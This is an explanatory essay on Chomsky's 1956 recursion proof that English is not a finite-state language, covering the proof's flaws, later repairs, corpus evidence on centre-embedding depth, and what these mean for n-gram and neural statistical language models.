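# Chomsky's recursion argument against Markov models of language, and whether it applies to statistical learners

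## Grammars, Markov models and statistical learners

In 1956, the linguist Noam Chomsky published a mathematical argument, based on recursion, about what kind of device can generate the sentences of a human language. English sentences can contain other sentences, which can contain further ones, and English grammar sets no limit on the depth. Chomsky concluded that no finite-state Markov model, a device that picks each word with only a fixed amount of memory of what came before, can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. People still cite the argument against systems that learn language from statistics, including the neural networks behind today's chatbots. It is much less clear that the argument applies to these systems than that it works against finite-state Markov models.

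The sentence "The rats that the cat that the dogs chase bites eat the cheese" is awkward but grammatical. It says that the dogs chase the cat, the cat bites the rats, and the rats eat the cheese. A device that produces this sentence one word at a time, from left to right, has produced three nouns and no verb by the time it reaches "dogs". It must then produce three verbs in the reverse order of their nouns: plural for the dogs, singular for the cat, and plural for the rats. A fourth noun before the first verb would require a fourth verb. If English sets no limit on the number of these nouns, how can a device with fixed memory keep track of the verbs it still has to produce? And if it can't, does that count against every method that learns language by predicting the next word?

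### Languages as sets of strings

*Three Models for the Description of Language*, the 1956 paper containing Chomsky's impossibility proof, defines a language as a finite or infinite set of sentences, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. If the symbols are words, English is the set of all grammatical word sequences, which includes "John ate a sandwich" but not "Sandwich a ate John". A grammar of the language is a device that produces every string in the set and no others. A device that emits English words in any order is not a grammar of English, because it also produces ungrammatical strings, and neither is a device that prints only "John ate a sandwich", because it misses every other sentence.

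The definition leaves out what sentences mean and how often people use them. It also treats every string as either grammatical or ungrammatical, although speakers are unsure about many of them. In *Syntactic Structures*, the book that brought these ideas to a wide audience, Chomsky (1957) proposed finding the simplest grammar that classifies the clear cases correctly and using it to decide the doubtful ones.

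The grammar must also be finite. The set of sentences is infinite on the usual view, so the grammar can't list them all, and some part of it must be reusable.

### Finite-state grammars and n-gram models

The simplest reusable device is a finite-state grammar, which has a fixed number of internal states and emits one word each time it moves from one state to another. Chomsky's example in *Syntactic Structures* generates "the man comes" and "the men come". The machine starts by emitting "the" and moving to a second state. From there, "man" leads to a state that allows only "comes", and "men" leads to a state that allows only "come". If a loop is added so that "old" leads from the second state back to itself, the machine also generates "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on without end.

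The current state is such a machine's only memory, so if two different beginnings lead to the same state, the same continuations can follow both.

A finite-state grammar with a probability on each move is a Markov model in the broad sense. An n-gram model is a special case in which the state is the last n−1 words. A trigram model (n = 3) chooses the next word from the previous two, and a ten-gram model from the previous nine. This restriction is severe, and *Generative Capacity and Natural Language* (2016), a set of lecture notes on formal grammar, shows why with two sentences, "The mother of John is dead" and "The parents of John are dead". A speaker can insert "the father of" between "of" and "John" any number of times. The choice between "is" and "are" still depends on the second word of the sentence, but each insertion puts three more words between that word and the verb. At the third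 insertion, the second word is no longer among the nine that a ten-gram model uses. An n-gram model fails once the number of insertions exceeds (n−4)/3.

A finite-state grammar can easily enforce this agreement with two separate tracks, one that begins with "mother" and ends with "is" and another that begins with "parents" and ends with "are". Each track has its own loop for "the father of", so the first noun determines the verb at any distance. Chomsky used an abstract example in 1956 to make the same point, that every n-gram process is a finite-state process but not every finite-state process is an n-gram process. Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, complains that the "old man" machine, the only example of an infinite finite-state language in *Syntactic Structures*, is near the bottom of the class in complexity, and that later writers have confused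 the whole class with its simplest members. A finite-state grammar can handle a dependency over any distance, but it has trouble when the number of unfinished dependencies can grow without limit.

### Context-free grammars and recursion

A context-free grammar has rules that each rewrite a single category, whatever surrounds it. For example, the rule Sentence → NP V NP rewrites a sentence as a noun phrase (NP), a verb (V) and another noun phrase. The simplest rule for noun phrases is NP → the N, where N stands for a noun. The grammar generates a sentence by starting with the symbol "Sentence" and replacing categories until only words are left.

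So far this grammar produces only short sentences like "the dog chased the cat". It can produce infinitely many sentences if it has recursion, a rule or set of rules that can apply to its own output, so that a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind. The argument that follows depends on where the inner phrase sits within the outer one.

| Kind of recursion | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
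| Left-branching | NP → NP's N | the dog's owner's neighbour |
| Right-branching | NP → the N that V NP | the cat that bit the rat that ate the cheese |
| Centre-embedding | NP → the N that NP V | the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit |

The centre-embedding rule turns NP into "the rat that NP bit". A second use turns the inner NP into "the cat that NP chased", and the rule NP → the N replaces the last NP with "the dog". Each use of the centre-embedding rule adds a noun and a verb together, with an NP between them that can be expanded again, so the numbers of nouns and verbs stay matched at any depth.

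Ignoring the particular words, this is the pattern linguists write as aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Two rules generate it, Z → ab and Z → aZb. English comes close to the bare pattern in "People people people see see see," a grammatical sentence meaning that people who are seen by people whom other people see can see. *Generative Capacity and Natural Language* notes that a run of "people" followed by a run of "see" is grammatical only when the two runs are equally long.

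A finite-state grammar can generate left and right recursion but not unbounded centre-embedding. In the right-branching example, once the machine has emitted "the cat that bit", it has nothing earlier left to complete, so it can return to the state from which it would begin any noun phrase. In the left-branching example, a loop that adds another possessive and noun is enough. Each layer of centre-embedding adds a verb that the machine must still produce, and because the number of layers is unlimited, no finite number of states can keep track of them all. Proving that English itself has this property requires more care.

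Chomsky proved in *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959) that every context-free grammar that is not self-embedding generates a language that some finite-state grammar can also generate. A grammar is self-embedding if some category in it can expand into itself with words on both sides. The converse does not hold, because the rules Z → a and Z → aZa are self-embedding but generate only strings with an odd number of a's, which a two-state machine can also generate. Centre-embedding puts a language beyond finite-state grammars only if the material on the left constrains the material on the right, as each noun in the rat sentence requires its own verb.

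### Markov's letters and Shannon's English

Markov models of text are older than Chomsky's theory of grammar. The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov began work on chains of dependent events in 1906, during a dispute with Pavel Nekrasov. According to Hayes (2013), in *First Links in the Markov Chain*, Nekrasov had argued that the law of large numbers holds only for independent events, and had drawn conclusions about free will from this. Markov proved that the law also holds for some dependent events. In 1913 he applied his theory to the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, which he sorted by hand into 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. If neighbouring letters were independent, he would have expected about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but he counted 1,104. The next letter was a vowel about 66 per cent of the time after a consonant and about 13 per cent of the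 time after a vowel.

Link explains in *Traces of the Mouth* that Markov wanted real material on which to check results he had already derived. Markov did not comment on what the numbers might mean for Russian, Link adds, so this was not a theory of language.

The engineer Claude Shannon brought the idea into linguistics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he wanted to know how far the statistical regularities of messages could save capacity on a telegraph or telephone line, so he needed a mathematical description of a source of English text. He built a series of approximations. Choosing words independently, at their normal frequencies, produced "representing and speedily is an good apt". Next he matched the frequencies of word pairs. To do this without tables, he opened a book at random and copied a word, then opened it elsewhere, read on until that word appeared, copied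 the word after it, and repeated the process with the new word. The output began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Any two neighbouring words fit together, and longer stretches often do, but the passage as a whole makes no sense. Shannon noted that the resemblance to English increased noticeably at each step, and inferred that a sufficiently complex random process could represent such a source satisfactorily. He stopped at word pairs because the next step would have taken enormous labour.

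Shannon described these processes as Markov processes with a finite number of states. Eight years later Chomsky, citing Shannon's work, introduced the finite-state grammar as a "familiar conception" of language. It was a serious proposal at the time, and Shannon's approximations to English gave it some appeal. If each longer context brings the output closer to English, perhaps extending the context far enough would produce a grammar of English.

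### What counts as a statistical learner

A statistical learner, in the broad sense relevant to this debate, is any procedure that chooses or adjusts a model of language by its fit to data. Examples include counting word pairs in a book, estimating the probabilities of rules in a probabilistic context-free grammar, and training a neural network with billions of parameters.

These have a common format. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, start from the usual informal definition of a language model: for every possible string of words so far, it supplies a probability for each possible next word, and for the string ending there. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the steps. For "the man comes" it is

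p(the) × p(man | the) × p(comes | the man) × p(end | the man comes),

where the bar means "given". The notation hides an important fact. Every probability distribution over finite strings can be broken up this way, including one that comes from a grammar with unlimited centre-embedding. Next-word prediction is therefore compatible with any grammar at all. An n-gram model is limited because it discards everything except the last n−1 words, and that is an extra assumption which other predictors need not make. (The definition has a technical wrinkle as well: some sets of next-word probabilities give weight to sequences that never end, so that the probabilities of the finite sentences add up to less than one.)

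The transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, makes no such cut within the text it is given, although its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. It splits the text into words or pieces of words and represents each as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every list with information from earlier positions, using a mechanism called attention to compute, for each position, how much weight the others should get. The final layer produces a probability for each possible next piece. During training, which involves vast amounts of text but no hand-written rules about noun phrases, an algorithm repeatedly compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next and adjusts the network's numbers to make that piece slightly more probable. To write, the system picks a next piece, adds it to the text and runs again.

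### Representing, learning and explaining

Much of the dispute over Chomsky's argument comes from running together three questions about such models.

A model can represent a language if some setting of its states, rules or numbers generates the right set of strings. Chomsky's 1956 proof is about representation in one class of models, finite-state machines. It shows that no finite-state machine generates the right set, so a better method of finding one would not help.

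A model may be able to represent a pattern that it could not learn from data. *Finitary Models of Language Users*, a 1963 chapter by the psychologist George Miller and Chomsky, considers a sentence that begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house", in which fourteen words separate "people" from its verb, "are". An n-gram model could represent that agreement with a context of fifteen words. But with a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10⁴⁵ possible contexts of that length, and no library holds enough text to estimate a probability for each by counting. Similarly, the few noun-phrase rules above represent unlimited nesting but do not specify how a child or a program would arrive at them from a finite sample of speech. Chomsky treated the choice of a grammar from a finite corpus as a central problem of linguistic theory, separate from the formal limits of each kind of grammar.

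Explaining human language takes more than generating the right set of strings. In "They are flying planes", "they" can refer to specks on the horizon or to the pilots. A phrase structure grammar gives the sentence two derivations, one for each reading. Chomsky argued that there is no obvious reason for a finite-state grammar to provide two paths for it. Two devices could therefore generate identical strings but differ in whether they give this sentence two analyses.

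Explaining how speakers behave is another difficulty, because people get lost in the rat sentence after two or three layers. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker's grammar allows, from performance, which is what the speaker manages in practice. *Finitary Models of Language Users* stresses this distinction and compares it to the difference between knowing arithmetic and answering sums. It grants that people, like any device with bounded memory, cannot produce all and only the sentences of their language. By its standard, a good model of a speaker should fail where speakers fail, which no one requires of a grammar.

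## Chomsky's proof that English is not a finite-state language

Chomsky's 1956 argument rests on two claims. The first is that every finite-state grammar has a maximum number of dependencies that it can leave open at one point in a sentence. The second is that English has no such maximum. If both are true, no finite-state grammar generates all the sentences of English and nothing else. Both claims had problems as Chomsky first stated them, but the conclusion can still be soundly proved if one accepts certain judgements about some very odd sentences.

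### Dependencies and dependency sets

Chomsky's basic notion is a dependency between two positions in a sentence. A sentence has an (i, j)-dependency, with i before j, if one can replace the word at i so that the result is no longer in the language, and then replace the word at j so that it is again. "The man comes" has a (2, 3)-dependency. Changing "man" to "men" gives "the men comes", which is not English, and then changing "comes" to "come" gives "the men come", which is.

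A dependency set is a collection of such pairs from a single sentence. No two pairs can share a position, and every earlier word must come before every later word. A machine producing the sentence from left to right therefore reaches a point where it has emitted every word that creates a requirement and none of the words that satisfy one. Its state at that point has to record all the information it needs about the requirements.

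Chomsky claimed that if a sentence has a dependency set with m pairs, any finite-state grammar for the language needs at least 2ᵐ states. He gave no derivation, but presumably each of the m earlier positions can hold either the original word or its replacement, so the machine must distinguish 2ᵐ combinations. A grammar with a fixed number of states would therefore limit m across the whole language, so a language with no limit on m could not be finite-state.

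### Three artificial languages

Chomsky applied this condition to three languages whose only words are a and b. The first, aⁿbⁿ, contains every run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb. The mirror-image language contains every string followed by its reverse, such as abba and baab. The copy language contains every string followed by itself, such as abab and baabaa.

The mirror-image language passes the dependency test. Changing the first letter of abba gives bbba, which is not a mirror image, but changing the last letter as well gives bbbb, which is. The two middle letters depend on each other in the same way. A mirror-image sentence of length 2m has m such pairs, with position 1 paired with position 2m, position 2 with position 2m−1, and so on inwards.

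The figure of 2ᵐ is the number of possible first halves of length m, each of which has its own second half. If a machine passed through the same state at the midpoint of two sentences with different first halves, it could also produce the first half of one followed by the second half of the other, which is not a mirror image. So the machine needs a separate state for every first half, and since m can be as large as one likes, no finite number of states is enough.

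In the copy language, position 1 pairs with position m+1, position 2 with m+2, and so on, so the dependencies cross instead of nesting. A finite-state grammar fails on both languages, but the difference matters for the phrase structure grammars that Chomsky wanted to use instead. Chomsky's *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956), a short report, gives four rules that generate the mirror-image language: Z → aZa, Z → bZb, Z → aa and Z → bb. No set of rules of this kind generates the copy language.

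In a footnote, Chomsky allows the replacement to be an empty symbol, so that replacing a letter can mean deleting it. The test needs this rule to apply to aⁿbⁿ. Deleting an a from aabb gives abb, which is not in the language, and deleting a b as well gives ab, which is. Without the rule, aabb would have no dependencies under this test, because replacing one letter with another leaves the length unchanged and aabb is the only sentence of length four in the language.

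This gives aⁿbⁿ its dependency sets, but the figure of 2ᵐ is now wrong. In the finite language that contains aⁿbⁿ only for n up to ten, the longest sentence has ten pairs, so by Chomsky's claim a machine for this language would need 1,024 states. About twenty are enough, because the machine only has to count up to ten a's and then count down again, without tracking which a goes with which b.

A more direct proof that aⁿbⁿ is not a finite-state language doesn't use dependency sets. Every string in this language is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a machine for it must be in a different state after each possible run of a's. If the machine has a fixed number of states, two runs of different lengths must leave it in the same state. Hunter (2020), in *The Chomsky Hierarchy*, uses runs of 73 and 94 a's as an example. If both runs leave the machine in the same state, and it accepts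 94 a's followed by 94 b's, then it also accepts 73 a's followed by 94 b's, which is not in the language.

In some machines, the same beginning can lead to several states. Hunter's version of the proof covers these machines by comparing the whole set of states that each beginning can lead to. A machine with k states has at most 2ᵏ such sets, so it still cannot distinguish infinitely many beginnings. The general result behind this is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings belong to the same class if exactly the same continuations complete them, and a language is finite-state if and only if the number of classes is finite.

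### A mistake in the definition

The general claim about dependency sets has a counterexample, which is a worse problem than the wrong figure for aⁿbⁿ. The counterexample is the language of all strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of b's. A machine with two states generates it, using one state for an even count so far and the other for an odd count. The string aaaaaa is in the language, since it has no b's. Changing any one letter to b makes the count odd, and changing a second letter to b makes it even again. So the position pairs (1, 6), (2, 5) and (3, 4) all pass Chomsky's test. Longer strings of a's have more such pairs, without limit. Chomsky's condition therefore implies that no finite-state grammar can generate this language, although the two-state machine does.

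The 1956 definition fails because it covers only one pair of replacements at a time. In the mirror-image language, a changed letter can be corrected only by changing the letter in one particular place, and the machine must keep track of all these pairs. In the even-number language, a second change anywhere corrects the first, so the machine only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

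Chomsky changed the definition for a 1965 reprint of the paper. Pullum reports that a footnote in the reprint credits E. Assmuss with pointing out a defect in the original. Under the new definition, making any group of the earlier replacements together must give an ungrammatical result until the corresponding group of later replacements is made, and only one way of pairing the positions may work. The even-number language no longer qualifies, because changing two of the earlier a's to b's already gives another sentence of the language. Pullum also mentions Svenonius's 1957 objection that m states are enough where Chomsky required 2ᵐ. This would not affect the conclusion about English, since m also grows without limit.

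The results about the three artificial languages still hold. One can prove each directly by showing that a machine must tell apart infinitely many beginnings. It is harder to determine whether English is like these languages.

### If, either and the man who said that

Chomsky's evidence from English consists of three sentence frames, in which each S stands for any declarative sentence:

- If S₁, then S₂.
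- Either S₃, or S₄.
- The man who said that S₅, is arriving today.

According to Chomsky, "if" and "then" depend on each other, as do "either" and "or", and "man" and "is". S₁, S₃ and S₅ each lie between two dependent words, and any of the three frames can fill these places. The sentence "If either the man who said that it rained is arriving today or Anna is ill, then we wait" uses all three frames. The table follows a machine that produces this sentence from left to right, and lists the words it still has to produce to close the frames it has opened.

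| Words just produced | Closing words still to come, in order |
|---|---|
| If | then |
| either | or, then |
| the man | is, or, then |
| who said that it rained | is, or, then |
| is arriving today | or, then |
| or Anna is ill | then |
| then we wait | none |

Each opening word adds an item to the front of the list, and each closing word removes the item at the front, so the last frame to open is the first to close, as in the mirror-image language. The machine must store the items in order, not just their number, because "if either" requires "or" and then "then", while "either if" requires the reverse order. With just these two frames, three opening words can form eight sequences, each with its own list of closing words, and m opening words can form 2ᵐ.

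Chomsky concluded that parts of English have the same properties as his artificial languages, and that English is therefore not a finite-state language. He assumed that English grammar sets no limit on this kind of nesting. He accepted that a finite-state grammar would be possible if there were such a limit, but thought it would be too complex to be of much use.

*Syntactic Structures* repeated the argument in a simpler form the following year, and readers have often taken the book to contain the proof, which Pullum denies. The book began as notes for undergraduate lectures at MIT, and it only sketches an argument and refers the reader to the 1956 paper. According to Pullum, the paper doesn't contain a complete proof either, because Chomsky never properly connected the mathematics to the facts of English.

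### A finite-state language can have parts that are not finite-state

The step from parts of English to the whole is invalid. Levelt (1974), in *Formal Grammars in Linguistics and Psycholinguistics*, gives a simple counterexample, the language of all strings of a's and b's. A machine with a single state generates this language by emitting a or b at every step. The language contains every string in the mirror-image language, which no finite-state machine can generate without also generating other strings. The one-state machine never has to check whether two halves match, because the mismatched strings are in the language as well.

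For the same reason, Chomsky needed to show both that English has sentences in which "if" and "then" match at every depth and that strings in which they don't match are not English. Levelt points out that Chomsky didn't show the second, and that it is false. "If John sleeps he snores" has an "if" without a "then", and "John drank coffee, then he left" has a "then" without an "if". "Either" and "or" have the same problem, since "or" can appear without "either", as in "Anna is ill or the train is late."

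English speakers can leave out "then" after an "if", and they can also use "then" without an "if", so the frame with "if" and "then" doesn't establish anything as it stands. The proof would still work if only the first were possible. In that case the number of "then"s could not exceed the number of "if"s, and a language of a's followed by at most as many b's is still not finite-state, because k b's can follow k a's but not any smaller number of a's.

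Chomsky could have seen this from his own definition, under which a dependency holds with respect to a language, here English as a whole. To show that "if" and "then" depend on each other, he would have needed a replacement for "if" that produces a string outside English, not just one that no longer fits the frame.

Daly (1972), in *On Arguments Against the Empirical Adequacy of Finite State Grammar*, examined Chomsky's argument in detail and rejected it, along with another by Bar-Hillel and Shamir. Pullum says Daly later spent many pages trying to work out how Chomsky's examples could support a sound argument. Pullum doubts that English has any pair of words in which the first always requires the second later in the sentence.

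### Repairing the proof with a finite-state pattern

One can repair the argument without finding such a pair. Levelt credits the repair to a personal communication from H. Brandt Corstius. It uses the fact that the strings common to two finite-state languages also form a finite-state language. If the machines that generate the two languages run side by side and emit a word only when both can emit it, they act as a single machine with one state for each combination of their states. If one machine has 50 states and the other has 6, the combined machine needs at most 300. Kornai notes in *The counterrevolutionary* that Chomsky and Miller themselves published a proof in 1958 that covers this fact.

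Now take the following pattern, in which n and m can be any whole numbers from 1 upwards:

William (whom William)ⁿ succeededᵐ succeeded William

Each superscript is the number of times a word or phrase is repeated. When n and m are both 1, the pattern gives "William whom William succeeded succeeded William," which means that the second William succeeded the first, who had succeeded the third. When both are 2, it gives "William whom William whom William succeeded succeeded succeeded William." Because n and m can vary independently, a small finite-state machine with two loops can generate every string that fits the pattern, including those that are not English.

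Suppose that English is a finite-state language. Then the strings that belong to both English and the pattern must also form a finite-state language. Each "whom William" opens a relative clause that needs a verb, so these are the strings in which n equals m. They have the form aⁿbⁿ, with longer words in place of a and b, and no finite-state machine generates that language. English is therefore not a finite-state language.

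Levelt adds that some speakers accept leaving out occurrences of "succeeded". For them, the grammatical strings are those in which n is at least as large as m. These strings don't form a finite-state language either, so the proof works on both judgements.

Unlike Chomsky's frames, the pattern picks out a region of English in which we can examine mismatched strings as well as matched ones, and it does so by a method that always keeps a finite-state language finite-state. Pullum makes the general point that part of a language shows something about the whole only if we extract it by an operation of this kind.

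The same method repairs Chomsky's frame with "man" and "is". A finite-state machine can generate the pattern consisting of any sequence of "the man who said that" and "the men who said that", then "it rained", then any sequence of "is arriving today" and "are arriving today". One grammatical sentence that fits this pattern is "The man who said that the men who said that it rained are arriving today is arriving today," which becomes ungrammatical if "are" and "is" are exchanged. Each noun needs one verb that agrees with it in number, and the verbs must come in the reverse order of the nouns. The grammatical sentences in the pattern therefore form the mirror-image language with "it rained" in the middle. English sentences in which "man" occurs without "is" don't affect the argument, because the pattern excludes them.

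The mathematics is now sound, but the evidence about English is still open to dispute. Nobody says sentences like the one with four Williams, yet the proof requires that it be grammatical, that its counterpart with a hundred Williams be grammatical too, and that the same string with one verb too many be ungrammatical. Levelt considers the proof only as strong as the observations behind it. He would rather linguists adopt it as an axiom that natural languages are not finite-state than present it as a theorem. That seems fair. One can prove that a language with certain sentences and without certain others is not finite-state, but whether English is such a language depends on how one extends speakers' judgements from short sentences to sentences that nobody can follow.

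### Why n-gram models fail sooner

The proof covers probabilistic Markov models as well as plain finite-state grammars. Probabilities affect how often the machine produces a string, but they don't let it produce any new strings. So if a finite-state Markov model assigns nonzero probability to every sentence of English, it must also assign nonzero probability to some strings that are not English.

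Examples that n-gram models cannot handle are often irrelevant to this proof, as the sentences about John's mother and parents showed. Chomsky's abstract example from 1956 is a machine with three states that starts and finishes every sentence in its first state. From there it can emit an a, move to a second state, emit any number of b's, and return by emitting another a. Or it can emit a c, move to a third state, emit any number of b's, and return by emitting another c. The machine thus produces abba and cbbbc but never abbc.

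No n-gram model can do the same, because n−1 b's fill its context. For example, a trigram model that produces both abba and cbbc will also produce abbc. Yet the sentence never has more than one open dependency, between its first and last symbols, and the machine needs just one state for each possible first symbol.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who defends statistical models, gives an English equivalent in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*: "I never, ever, ever, ever, ... fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment." "Ever" can be repeated any number of times, but the verb must still agree with the subject, so "I" takes "fiddle" and "she" takes "fiddles". Eight "ever"s after "never" are enough to put the subject outside the nine words that a ten-gram model uses to predict the verb.

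Norvig agrees that this is a valid objection to Markov chains of words, but notes that a finite-state model that is not a chain can get the sentences right. He describes the chain's limit in terms of its number of states, which is a little misleading, because the limit depends on how many words of context the chain uses. A model with two separate tracks again solves the problem, with only five states before the verb: a starting state, two states for sentences that begin with "I", and two for sentences that begin with "she". A chain with a state for every possible sequence of nine words has an enormous number of states and still fails.

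Chomsky made a similar point in another footnote to the 1956 paper. He observed that for any n, there is a string of n+1 words whose first n words can occur together in English, as can its last n, but which can't occur as a whole in any sentence. His example was "the man who said that", followed by a long enough sentence and then "are" instead of "is". Chomsky also argued that increasing n brings an n-gram model no closer to a grammar of English, but he based this on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the relation between frequency and grammaticality, not on nesting.

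A second track is enough to handle a single long-distance agreement, but the number of tracks needed doubles with each added level of nesting. In the sentences about men who said that it rained, each noun can be singular or plural, so a machine needs two tracks for one level of nesting, four for two levels and 1,024 for ten.

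## Does finite memory undo the proof? Speakers, computers and context windows

The repaired proof that English is not finite-state depends on sentences with any number of Williams, but nobody has ever needed a sentence with a hundred of them. Human brains are finite, as are the computers that run language models. If English stops at some fixed depth of centre-embedding, a finite-state grammar can generate all of it, and that grammar may not have to be large. The machine that needed 1,024 tracks for ten levels of nesting needs only eight tracks for three levels.

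### How deep centre-embedding goes

Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples of multiple centre-embedding in English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. The deepest examples in writing had three levels, and even two levels were practically absent from speech. Karlsson traces the construction to written language, beginning with the long periodic sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy, and concludes that unlimited centre-embedding is not a central feature of language in use.

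Karlsson found no sentence in the collection like "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt," in which one object relative clause sits inside another. The repaired version of Chomsky's argument relies on this construction, as in "William whom William whom William succeeded succeeded succeeded William." On this evidence, people don't use it even at two levels.

It doesn't follow that English grammar forbids this construction, or a fourth level of any other. *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, which draws on English, Finnish, German and Swedish corpora, finds no grammatical limit on embedding at the end of a clause, as in "the cat that bit the rat that ate the cheese". Yet each further level is about a seventh as frequent as the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. If multiple centre-embedding declined at the same rate from the second level onwards, 119 examples would include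 only about two at the fourth. Centre-embedding is harder to follow, so its frequency presumably falls faster. The absence of a fourth level from Karlsson's collection is therefore weak evidence for a grammatical limit.

A much larger study of a different question found no limit. Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, automatically parsed about 536 million sentences from Wikipedia and news sites in 17 languages. For each sentence, they counted the embeddings between the main clause and the deepest clause. The frequencies fell smoothly from one level to twenty, without a sudden cutoff, and fell less steeply at greater depths. They also compared sentences that had at least eight embeddings with 100 random rearrangements of each sentence's clauses, and the real sentences were not consistently shallower.

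These counts combine centre-embedding with embedding at the end of a clause, which a finite-state grammar handles easily. One of the study's examples, "The girl who likes cars that run fast has arrived", has a depth of two by this measure, but after "fast" the speaker has only one dependency left to complete, between "girl" and "has". Blasi and colleagues also noticed that some of the deepest embeddings came from garbled text, such as tables that their software had misread as sentences. Their result is evidence against a sharp limit on embedding in general, but it does not settle whether there is one on centre-embedding.

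### Kornai's case for a finite-state English

Some linguists think the evidence supports a finite-state grammar. In *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Kornai argues this from 1960s experiments by Miller and Isard and by Marks. According to Kornai, English speakers react to "the boss editor authors the newspaper hired liked hates laughed" just as they react to the same string with "cursed" added at the end. The first string has four nouns and four verbs, so it is grammatical if nesting has no limit, but no grammar of English allows the second, which has one verb too many.

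The repaired proof depends on this contrast, but if speakers can't tell the two strings apart, their reactions give a linguist no reason to count one as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical. Without unlimited centre-embedding, only left and right recursion and lists ("Tom, Dick and Harry") remain, and finite-state grammars can handle these. Kornai therefore thinks that parsimony favours the smaller class of languages.

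Kornai also estimates how many states the machine would need. He first treats each neuron as a small finite automaton. If the relevant part of the brain has at most 10⁸ cells, each with up to 1,000 states, then 10 to the power of a billion states are enough. His second estimate, which is far lower, relies on his claim that speakers can always complete the beginning of a grammatical sentence with at most four more words. Assuming 10,000 classes of interchangeable words, he calculates that at most 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, states can still lead to a complete sentence. He expects the true number to be nearer 10,000, or between 10⁶ and 10⁷ if the machine must also handle the forms of words.

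The figure of 10¹⁶ is hard to accept as a proven ceiling. The claim about four words already assumes shallow nesting, because a sentence with five nouns that still need their verbs must have at least five more words. The calculation also has a gap, because 10,000 word classes limit a state to 10,000 successors in one step, but any number of states can lead to the same one. Each state determines a set of possible endings, and there are vastly more such sets than endings. Kornai's lower figures are educated guesses about English, and they are reasonable if nesting stops at two or three levels.

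Even on Kornai's view, n-gram models are too weak, because they can't enforce agreement over unlimited distances.

### A speaker with the rules but too little memory

The standard reply is that these experiments and corpora measure performance, while the proof concerns competence. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky make this distinction more precise by comparing two devices. One stores all the rules of a recursive grammar but has too little working space to apply them to deeply nested sentences. The other was designed to handle only the sentences the first can manage. The two behave identically until they get more memory. The first can then handle more deeply nested sentences without further instruction, but the second needs a new design.

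Miller and Chomsky conclude that only the first device is a plausible model of a speaker, since people do improve when they have memory aids. They cite no experiment, but readers can easily test this themselves. With a pencil, a reader can pair the nouns and verbs in the sentence about the boss, the editor, the authors and the newspaper, and find that "cursed" has no subject. The reader doesn't need to learn a new rule for the fourth noun.

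Speakers can also change their judgment of a sentence without using a pencil. Kornai quotes Matthews's observation that people typically call "the editor authors the newspaper hired liked laughed" ungrammatical if they see it first, but grammatical if they have just read a clearer version, such as "the editor whom the authors the newspaper hired liked laughed". Matthews used this to argue that speakers have no reliable procedure for judging sentences. Kornai attributes the change to the order of presentation and recommends shuffling the sentences. On either account, a speaker's first reaction is a poor guide to what their grammar allows, which weakens the argument from the 1960s experiments.

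A finite device can follow a recursive grammar up to a limit. *Finitary Models of Language Users* describes a procedure that builds a finite-state device from a context-free grammar and a number m. The device can give each sentence the structure the grammar assigns to it, as long as no category is nested inside itself more than m times. Handling deeper nesting requires a larger m but no change to the grammar. Miller and Chomsky also explain why languages might keep constructions that quickly become unusable. Speakers avoid the difficult cases and often have an easier paraphrase. For example, instead of "if, whenever X then Y, then Z", they can say "Z if whenever X, then Y", which has less nesting.

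The reply is good, but it makes the proof about the sentences a speaker could handle with unlimited memory. A fair comparison has to allow a machine unlimited memory too. With a longer context, an n-gram model that stores a separate probability for each context has to learn a new set of probabilities, while a program that keeps a list of unfinished clauses can just keep a longer list.

### What a limit on depth would cost

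Chomsky's other defence, which doesn't require English to be infinite, is that a finite-state grammar for limited nesting would be too complex to be of much use. Such a grammar must exist, because even a list of all the sentences is one. Chomsky added that linguists generally treat languages as infinite to simplify the description. A grammar without loops or recursion would be little better than a list.

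Strings of brackets show how many states a machine needs to handle nesting of limited depth. One bounded Dyck language contains all correctly nested strings of round and square brackets up to some maximum depth D. It includes ([ ]) but not ([ )], and its two kinds of bracket behave like "if … then" and "either … or". A machine that produces these strings must keep track of which brackets are open, and in what order. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) describes a machine with one state for each possible list of open brackets. There is one empty list, two lists with one bracket, four with two, and so on up to 2ᴰ lists with D brackets, which makes 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 states in all. No two of these states can be merged, because each list requires a different sequence of closing brackets.

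A context-free grammar without a depth limit needs only three rules: S → (S)S, S → [S]S, and a rule that replaces S with nothing. A grammar with a separate numbered category for each level can enforce a depth limit of D exactly, using 3D + 1 rules.

| Maximum depth | States in the finite-state machine | Rules in a context-free grammar with the same limit | Bits needed to store the current state |
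|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 31 | 11 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 61 | 21 |

At depth three, which Karlsson found in writing, the finite-state machine needs only 15 states to track two kinds of dependency. English has many more than two kinds, but even with 100 the machine would need 1,010,101 states, which a computer can easily store. Chomsky's claim that the machine would be uselessly complex is convincing at depth twenty but much less so at depth three.

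The last column raises another difficulty for the claim, because a machine with two million states needs only 21 bits to record which state it is in. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* proves that the memory needed grows only in proportion to the nesting depth times the logarithm of the number of bracket types. So the finite-state grammar is large when written out state by state, but a short program with a little memory can do the same job.

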